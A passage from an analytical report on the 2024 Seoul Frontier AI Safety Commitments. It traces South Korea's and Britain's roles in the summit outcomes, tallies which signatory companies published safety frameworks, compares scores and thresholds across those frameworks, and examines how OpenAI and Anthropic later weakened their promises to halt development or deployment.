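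| Subject | British paper, October 2023 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Before developing and before deploying a model, then continually | Before deployment, and before and during training as appropriate |
| Thresholds | Clear enough for several observers to agree on whether a model has reached one | Clear enough for someone to assess whether a model has breached one |
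| Mitigations | Choose them in advance for each threshold, then assess the remaining risk | Explain how the company will choose and apply them, and keep the remaining risk below the threshold |
| Stopping | Prepare to pause if the agreed mitigations are not in place | Do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the threshold |
| Telling governments | When a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment | Share details withheld from the public, as appropriate |
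| Accountability | Internal governance and outside checks, such as independent audits | Internal rules, responsibilities and resources |

The similarities are too close to be a coincidence. No Korean document from before the summit is known to contain a comparable scheme, and the Digital Bill of Rights set out general principles. So the British government was probably the main official source of the commitments' content.

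The British paper was more demanding than the Seoul text in several respects, including outside audits and early notice to governments. It also warned that a dangerous model could cause harm during internal deployment, a risk that critics later found missing from the Seoul text. But the paper was a set of options, and the British government stressed that it was not requiring any particular combination. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a single shorter list, including a promise to stop in extreme cases. South Korea took part in securing that agreement, which was an achievement in itself.

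The paper drew on research institutes, universities and civil society, and on practices that some companies already followed, so the scheme was not a British invention either. On the day the paper came out, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their safety policies at Donelan's request. The UK Government acknowledged in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that several companies were already putting capability scaling into practice. Anthropic's policy dated from the previous month. OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed out in Seoul that her company had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and said that the new commitments would spread such practices.

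The British government collected ideas from companies and researchers, published them as suggestions, and worked with South Korea to turn some of them into a joint promise. In their article before the summit, Yoon and Sunak said they would ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk", as Daum reported. Yoon therefore publicly supported the project, regardless of who was drafting it.

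The hosts have not disclosed which of them recruited each company. South Korea was the natural host to approach Samsung and Naver, and it had invited both to the leaders' session. There is no similar reason to credit it with recruiting the Chinese company Zhipu.ai or the two signatories from the United Arab Emirates. Britain kept the official list of signatories and added four more organisations in February 2025.

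The ministers' plan for thresholds probably has the same British origin. The October 2023 paper had already asked companies to define thresholds in consultation with governments. Donelan described the plan as part of a second phase of "our AI Safety agenda" and promised that Britain would continue to lead. An unnamed Korean presidential official told Nam before the summit that he expected noticeable progress in defining AI's risks and how to assess them, which shows support for the plan but not who proposed it.

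### The Network

Three governments had some claim to credit for the Network. In the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Sunak traced it to the institute Britain launched at Bletchley Park, and Donelan said that other nations had followed Britain's "call to arms". Britain set an early example, but the United States announced its own institute at the same summit, and having the first institute is different from proposing a network.

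The text of the Seoul Statement of Intent partly supports the British claim. In its opening sentence, leaders acknowledged the chair's statement on safety testing from the Bletchley Park leaders' session. On 20 May, the day before the leaders met, Canada and Britain also announced closer cooperation between Canada's planned institute and Britain's existing one. Governments were therefore already working together before the summit.

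The U.S. Department of Commerce claimed more credit over time. On 21 May, it wrote that it would "help launch" a network, building on what South Korea and other partners had achieved through the Statement of Intent. By the autumn, it treated Raimondo's announcement as the launch and no longer mentioned that Korean contribution. The earlier version is more reliable because American officials had nothing to gain from sharing the credit.

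Shortly after the summit, CSIS wrote that the Korean and British organisers had "secured" the Statement of Intent. Its later paper on the Network credited the United States with "spearheading" the initiative and argued that Washington should keep that lead, since any international safety practices would mainly affect American companies. Both accounts can be true if the hosts obtained the leaders' agreement and the Americans then organised the group. Washington did lead that later stage, when it hosted the first meeting. But CSIS was recommending a policy to American officials, and describing the Network as an American creation fitted that recommendation.

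Korean officials claimed less. In his opening speech, Yoon welcomed the "leading role" of Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes, and said Korea planned one of its own as a "node" in the global network. According to Korean press accounts, he also emphasised during the session the importance of connecting the institutes. Cho later praised the Statement of Intent for its "concrete action plans", though the leaders had assigned no tasks in it. South Korea had no institute of its own, so it was poorly placed to have designed the scheme, but it helped to obtain the agreement and then joined.

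### A venue for a British agenda, or a partner?

One reading of this evidence is that South Korea provided the host city for a British project, and little more than its name for the leaders' session. When reporters asked why the hosts had not invited China to that session, an official in Yoon's office said the countries at Bletchley Park had mainly decided the invitations among themselves. The most detailed passages on safety came from British or American work, and Britain announced them in its own terms.

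On this view, Korea's contribution weakened the project by diluting its focus on safety, and CSIS saw some merit in this complaint. Many other international bodies already discussed AI and economic growth, but few brought governments and leading developers together to discuss severe risks. The Center for AI Policy, a US campaign group, later urged the Network to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI" in *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes*. Brookings also thought the success of the series would depend on staying focused on safety.

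The two parts of this criticism conflict, because if South Korea only provided a venue, it cannot also have changed the agenda enough to harm it. The summit texts also do not show that the extra topics displaced safety. The Ministerial Statement has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and the safety paragraphs are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The companies also made their firmest promises at the Seoul summit.

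Dilution is a more serious charge when applied to the summit series as a whole. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada credited Korea with broadening the discussion and "setting the stage" for the Paris summit, where safety became one subject among several. Seoul may have made that easier by showing that a host could add its own priorities. But France would probably have widened the agenda anyway, for its own reasons. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics, and President Emmanuel Macron was already describing AI as a contest over talent, infrastructure and investment.

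The other reading is that South Korea kept the series going and made it less Western. CSIS judged that the summit had maintained momentum, and Brookings credited it with establishing continuity. Without a meeting in May 2024, fifteen months would have passed between Bletchley Park and Paris. The series might have continued anyway, since France had already agreed to host, but the companies would have had no summit in between at which to promise frameworks by a fixed deadline. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, called Korea an "important facilitator". His employer, the Korea Economic Institute of America, is a registered agent of a Korean public body, so the CSIS and Brookings assessments are better evidence.

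Korean companies became more visible. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, took part in the leaders' session, along with Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. SK Telecom and LG AI Research attended the ministers' meeting. There is less evidence of a wider Asian role, because South Korea's known contribution was to involve its own companies, and the non-Korean founding signatories of its business pledge were all North American.

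South Korea also had national goals. Park told reporters that leadership on AI norms would help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers. This ambition explains both its preference for innovation and its willingness to take on a safety summit that Britain had designed. Overall, the evidence fits the second reading better, although co-hosting the agreements did not mean writing them.

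The grades below measure how good the public evidence is that South Korea initiated each outcome. They do not measure its importance.

| Outcome | Signs of a Korean initiative | Signs of another origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Global Forum | The Foreign Ministry organised it and tied it to Yoon's earlier proposals | None | Conclusive |
| Low-power chips in the Ministerial Statement | Lee raised them at Bletchley Park and was promoting a Korean chip project | Wider concern about AI's use of energy | Strong |
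| Seoul AI Business Pledge | Korean forum, Korean minister and six Korean companies | Unknown drafters | Strong |
| Innovation and inclusivity on the agenda | Digital Bill of Rights, officials' plans and Yoon's speech | British "pro-innovation" policy, and Sunak's support | Fairly strong |
| Samsung and Naver as signatories of the company commitments | South Korea was their home government and had invited them | Britain's part in recruiting the sixteen companies | Moderate |
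| Content of the company commitments | Joint announcement with Britain | British paper of October 2023 and existing company policies | Weak |
| Ministers' plan for thresholds | A Korean official expected progress on defining risks | British paper and Donelan's claim to lead | Weak |
| The Network | Help in securing the Statement of Intent | Earlier British and American institutes, and American organisation of the first meeting | Weak |

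## Did the companies publish the frameworks they promised?

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. The eight that had not included all three Chinese companies, and Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai still had none in June 2026. Only six companies had frameworks that set thresholds and also gave conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model, as the standard set in Seoul called for.

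### The record

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the summit. Most of the others seem to have published theirs by about the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories and gave six an F. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from December 2025, six of the same sixteen had no framework on severe risks. The matching numbers suggest that the other ten had published something by the time they were graded, even if xAI had only a draft.

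The table combines METR's list with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The last column gives the date of the newest evidence for each company, which may have published or revised something since. A newer list from METR adds version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which has no date but follows version 3.3 of May 2026.

| Signatory | First framework | Latest evidence |
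|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul, in September 2023 | Version 3.4, May 2026 or later |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul, in 2023 | Version 2, June 2026 |
| Google | Before Seoul | Version 3.1, June 2026 |
| Meta | By the Paris deadline | Version 2, June 2026 |
| Amazon | By about the Paris deadline | In place, December 2025 |
| Cohere | By about the Paris deadline | In place, December 2025 |
| G42 | By about the Paris deadline | In place, December 2025 |
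| Microsoft | By about the Paris deadline | In place, December 2025 |
| Naver | By about the Paris deadline | In place, December 2025 |
| xAI | Draft first, final version in August 2025 | August 2025 version, June 2026 |
| Magic (late signatory) | By December 2025 | In place, December 2025 |
| Nvidia (late signatory) | By December 2025 | In place, December 2025 |
| IBM | None on severe risks | December 2025 |
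| Samsung Electronics | None on severe risks | December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | June 2026 |
| Zhipu.ai | None | June 2026 |
| MiniMax (late signatory) | None | December 2025 |
| 01.ai (late signatory) | None | December 2025 |

Counts of the missing frameworks differ because they treat IBM and Samsung differently. METR names six companies that published nothing. It mentions separately that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and that Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives the total as eight. Eight is the better count because the companies had promised frameworks for severe risks.

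American signatories were much more likely than the others to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven did, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Mistral AI, the only French signatory, had none when France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, and still had none sixteen months later.

A company can publish a framework before it has a frontier model, though it might argue that it has nothing to write about yet. Magic and G42 published policies under which they would start intensive testing only when their models approached the abilities of the leading ones. METR has also drafted a sample framework for developers without a frontier model.

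Zhipu.ai, now known as Z.ai, signed Chinese industry commitments that ask companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but these do not replace the framework it promised in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company's "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance. Indifference among its leaders does not seem to explain this, because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

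Mistral AI promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but it may have written one without publishing it. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office.

### xAI's draft and final version

xAI kept its promise late and only in part. Its draft contained specific thresholds for what a model could do, but it removed them from the final version, as Stelling and colleagues report. That version came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

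A month earlier, xAI had released its model Grok 4, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded the draft's thresholds. There is no public evidence that xAI removed the thresholds for this reason. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results.

The final version contains two numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty.

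xAI's final limits measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, while the draft's thresholds measured what the model could do. Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments allows either kind. But a model's underlying abilities can grow a great deal while its refusal rate stays the same, and the final limits would not detect that growth.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. This is a little harsh, since xAI describes the two thresholds as its criteria for deploying a system. But the company did not say who decides whether a model has met them.

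### SaferAI's assessment of the twelve frameworks

On the day the companies made their commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people paid almost no attention to the contents of the existing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, have since examined all twelve frameworks in detail.

The researchers scored each company on 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well but left important gaps, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Together they produced 780 scores, with quotations and reasons for each.

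The criteria belong to four areas:

- Risk identification is how a company finds risks, including ones it did not expect.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is how it decides how much risk to accept and turns that decision into measurable thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

The four areas count equally toward the overall score, although individual criteria have different weights. Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average of its four area scores, 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

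| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
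| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied its peers' best provision for every criterion. Governance has the highest potential score, probably because companies can borrow methods from older industries. Risk identification has the lowest median, but Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis the weakest area because ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it and even the best provisions combined reach only 39%.

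Some individual provisions were strong. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it brings out a model's full abilities during testing, and Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages.

Almost all the companies shared the worst gaps. None had a clear process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. None said what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no acceptable probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

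Vague wording made the frameworks hard to enforce. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause when a model's risks become unacceptable, and then continues development, outsiders can't show that it broke a commitment, because it never committed to pausing or defined an unacceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for improving companies' internal risk management than for holding companies accountable.

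The scores measure what a company wrote, so a company can score badly despite good practices if its document is short, or score well on detailed promises it ignores. A company could also get credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, but it is a reason to be cautious about that ranking.

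They also described their benchmark as aspirational and wrote that low scores "may be natural" in such a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. That explains why no company came close to 100%, but not why the median company scored only a third of what it could have by copying its peers.

Other assessors ranked the companies somewhat differently. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead and attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas other projects also consider safety research and test reports. For safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Both assessments ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest but found serious gaps in their frameworks.

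Z.ai received a D- from that panel without having published a framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team and signing relevant commitments.

### Thresholds and promises to stop

The Seoul commitments call for companies to set checkable risk thresholds (paragraph II) and to promise to stop developing or deploying a model if they cannot keep its risks below them (paragraph IV). METR recorded in December 2025 that nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three.

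Cohere had none of the three, though it counts as having published a framework. Its framework focused on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Cohere declined to cover AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, arguing that research on how likely such dangers are was not yet mature.

The next table compares five of the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

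| Company | Example of a threshold | Could an outsider check it? | What the company says about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | The model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test | Yes | It will halt development if its tests for dangerous abilities are not ready by then |
| OpenAI | AI brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Only with the company's internal records | It will halt development at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
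| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company | Only by comparing the model with every other available tool | It will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | The model gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in creating a new weapon of mass destruction | No, because it does not define "meaningful" | It will pause development and deployment until its safeguards are good enough |
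| Amazon | The model could cause severe risks to public safety in a listed field, such as cyberattacks | Only with a more precise definition | It will not deploy the model, but it sets no condition for halting development |

Magic's threshold, a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, is the easiest to check because anyone can run the benchmark, but it is the least informative about harm. Reaching it does not show that a model is dangerous, and Magic uses it as a signal to prepare more relevant tests. Meta and Microsoft describe the dangers themselves, but in terms that two competent evaluators could apply differently.

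Several promises to stop also have exceptions. Meta would not have to stop if a rival had already released a model that could carry out the automated break-in described in Meta's framework, because Meta's model would then not "uniquely enable" it. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision on deployment and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to consider competitors' behaviour when deciding whether their safeguards were sufficient, although Paragraph IV contains no exception for it.

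Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development. Their ranking on this point is debatable, because they gave 50% to xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, but 25% or less to Microsoft, which wrote that it "will pause".

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison, and the Future of Life Institute judges that all three have weakened their promises to stop.

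### A comparison with the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the earlier promises companies made to the Biden administration. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations, and looked for answers in what 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. On average, companies got a yes on 53.3% of the questions. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple did worst, with 4 (13.3%).

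The Seoul and White House figures measure different things. The Seoul figure, 60%, is the share of signatories that published a framework, while the slightly lower White House figure is an average over many tasks. A more informative comparison covers only the ten companies that made both sets of commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Eight of them published a Seoul framework, and the ten averaged 63% on the White House questions.

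The eight companies that published frameworks averaged 67.5% on those questions, compared with 45% for IBM and Inflection, which did not publish one. Ten companies are too few to prove a pattern, but the results suggest that companies that document their safety work for one government initiative tend to do the same for another. Cohere is a partial exception because it published a framework despite a White House score of about 43%.

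Outsiders can verify publication more easily than compliance because anyone can see whether a document exists and when it appeared. To check whether a company followed its framework, they would need to know which tests its staff ran, what the results were and who decided to release the model. The White House results followed the same pattern, with all 16 companies reporting what their models could do but only Anthropic disclosing a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

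Other companies may have such programmes without saying so. Wang and colleagues used only information from the companies themselves and scored a question as 0 when they found no adequate evidence. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may simply have kept their security measures secret, which can be a sensible precaution. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the scores described there fit 17%.)

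High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. Even with evidence to consult, the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, and a main reason was the ambiguous wording of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, each followed by a public report, for example six months later.

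There is little evidence of this kind for the Seoul commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice by June 2026, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still doing so. These descriptions appear to rest on the companies' own survey answers, which the institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify. Outsiders could tell that xAI had failed to share test results for Grok 4 because those results were supposed to be public. They probably would not have known if a company had skipped an internal test.

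## Did the Seoul commitments change what developers do?

The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to publish a safety framework, or to publish one sooner. There is much less evidence that the commitments have influenced decisions to stop or delay a model. The leading developers' frameworks are older than the summit, and in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its promise to stop without mentioning Seoul.

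### Frameworks older than the summit

Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy on 19 September 2023, eight months before the summit. ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, helped to write it and published a general outline for such policies a few days later, according to *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which FAS found structurally similar to the outline. In it, OpenAI credited others for publishing policies of this kind and referred to the voluntary commitments it had made that July. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the hosts announced the company commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) groups these three companies as the first wave.

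The Seoul summit cannot have caused the first two frameworks. Google DeepMind's case is less clear. It published its framework only days before the summit, so it probably knew what Britain and South Korea would ask for and may have timed the publication accordingly. But the British government had already pressed developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park meeting, and by May 2024 two rivals had already published frameworks that Google DeepMind could imitate. Anthropic (2026) claims that its own policy encouraged the other two companies. That account is flattering to Anthropic, but OpenAI's acknowledgement in 2023 supports it.

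### The companies that published before Paris

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver published their first frameworks between the Seoul summit and roughly the opening of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. These seven companies published within about nine months, compared with three companies in the eight months before Seoul. None of the six original signatories that missed the deadline had published a framework by December 2025.

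This pattern is the best evidence that the deadline mattered. If new laws or customer demand had been the main cause, more of the original signatories would probably have published later in 2025, when those laws were closer. xAI's draft also suggests that the deadline mattered, since a company with no date to meet has little reason to publish an unfinished policy. However, most of the companies that missed the deadline were not competing to build the most capable models, so they may have been under less pressure of any kind.

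Other causes also contributed. The EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI in the same months, and Pistillo noted in January 2025 that companies signing it would have to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" with much the same elements as the existing policies. Any developer that sold models in Europe therefore had a second reason to write one. Business customers may also have wanted assurances about the models they were buying, though public evidence of how much this mattered is hard to find.

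There is better evidence that developers imitate one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in its footnotes that the company's criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's framework, and that two of the company's internal reports parallel Anthropic's. This makes it harder to separate the effect of imitation from that of the summit. If the Seoul deadline prompted Meta to write down its criteria, then the summit also influenced OpenAI, which already had a framework before the summit.

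### Developers that never signed

All twelve frameworks that METR had listed by December 2025 came from companies that signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Tencent, which did not sign, had none on the list. Signing may have led companies to publish frameworks, but the companies most willing to publish one were also the most willing to promise one. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that the hosts never approached, but few leading developers outside China fit that description.

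Chinese companies offer a partial comparison, since 17 of them made their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. They promised to set up ways to manage risk throughout development and deployment, and to define risk baselines. Pistillo called this initiative similar to the Seoul commitments, and a baseline could work much like a threshold.

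The Chinese companies may have copied the Seoul text, but the resemblance could also come from earlier policies and research that both groups drew on. Either way, developers could adopt such language without joining the British and Korean list. Zhipu.ai signed both sets of commitments and still published no framework.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says that the policy "helps satisfy" the company's White House and Seoul commitments. In the same note, Anthropic named METR's work and emerging government proposals as the models for the policy's design. Anthropic first published the policy in 2023, before the summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot have been the original reason for it.

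By 2026, companies were more likely to cite the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer mentioned the Seoul commitments, but said the company used separate documents to comply with rules such as California's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI kept its older framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, which included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

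Legislators borrowed from the frameworks, so the laws are not a wholly separate cause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' policies as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The Seoul commitments may therefore have helped produce the legal pressure that later replaced them, by making frameworks normal practice before legislators required them.

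### How the promises to stop changed

In Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to halt a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise is the clearest test of whether companies accepted a real limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their wording on this point since the summit.

| Decision | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower (2023) | Only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (2025) |
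| OpenAI: further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower (2023) | Halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards (2025) |
| Anthropic: training | Pause if a model in training is as capable as one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place (2025) | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors, and "strongly consider" a pause in others (2026) |
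| Anthropic: release | Withdraw a model if neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim ones are possible (2025) | The same as for training (2026) |

#### OpenAI in April 2025

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk, from low to critical. The company scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second score determined what it could do with the model. This was close to what companies later promised in paragraph IV, because the limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

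In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the two lower levels, which it said had played no part in its practical work. A model with High capability now needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development too. This still formally satisfies paragraph IV, but "sufficiently minimize" is a vaguer standard than a score of medium. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

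One change made the framework stricter, because a model can meet the new test for the critical level of cyberattack capability long before it would meet the old one. The 2023 version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only in many well-protected, critical systems.

In the most disputed addition, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, and would lower its requirements only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

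Suppose a rival's model gives useful help in response to half of all dangerous requests, while OpenAI's does so for one in 100. Attackers will mostly use the rival's model. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until its model helps with one in 10, attackers will still prefer the rival's, so the total danger will hardly change and OpenAI will remain the more careful company. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had met all the provision's conditions. But its model would be ten times as likely to help an attacker who used it, and paragraph IV concerns the risk from a company's own model.

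In its defence, OpenAI could say that it had raised its threshold instead of crossing it. According to the text in AGORA, companies may define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and the availability of a more dangerous model could be one of them. That argument fits the wording of the commitments, but it would let the least careful developer loosen everyone else's limits.

The companies also promised in Seoul to publicly explain changes in their approach. OpenAI mostly did this. It included a change log in the new framework and described the main revisions, including the provision on competitors, in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But according to Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*, a former employee complained that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention that safety tests were no longer required for fine-tuned models, which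 are finished models given extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there was reason to expect a significant gain in capability. The announcement does not mention this.

#### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's change went further. In the May 2025 version of its policy, it described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If it could not implement the required safeguards, it would first try temporary ones that gave the same protection. If those also failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security against theft, delete the model's weights. It expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

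Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second category, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The version in force from July 2026 has two situations in which the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed:

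- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

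Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. A company with such a competitor is under the most pressure to continue, so an unconditional promise would matter most then. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too, but did not promise to.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. In 2025, Anthropic required stronger security once a model could automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. The 2026 promise to delay begins only when models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of such a doubling, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and also become 3 times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain.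 Doubling the pace would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), in one year. In July 2026, the company added that AI tools would not meet the doubling threshold by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It admitted that this threshold had been difficult to define in practice.

Anthropic justified the new approach by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would be less able to do safety research. It also said that some of the protections it had planned might be impossible without government help, citing a study by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its test results had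 not been clear enough. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

These are serious arguments against a unilateral promise to stop, but Anthropic had made that promise in Seoul along with its competitors. Under paragraph IV, a company asks whether the remaining risk is below a limit. Under the new policy, Anthropic explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so it could go ahead with a model whose risks it considered high. If its case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. That check is useful, but it does not restore the limit, so the new wording falls short of paragraph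 IV.

Anthropic did better on the duty to explain changes. It published an essay on its reasons and a log of every version. Its web page also links to marked-up comparisons for most of the recent revisions, though not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. It added regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. But it did not say how the new policy fits the Seoul commitments, which it had cited less than a year earlier. Anthropic would probably have addressed paragraph IV if it had regarded that paragraph as a serious constraint.

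Anthropic made a smaller revision in May 2025, the same month it first applied its stronger safeguards. It narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who can gain access to the systems that handle model weights. The company argued that the biological threats in question were more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from theft by a few employees. It published this reasoning, which may be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just as it starts to apply.

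### When a framework changed a release

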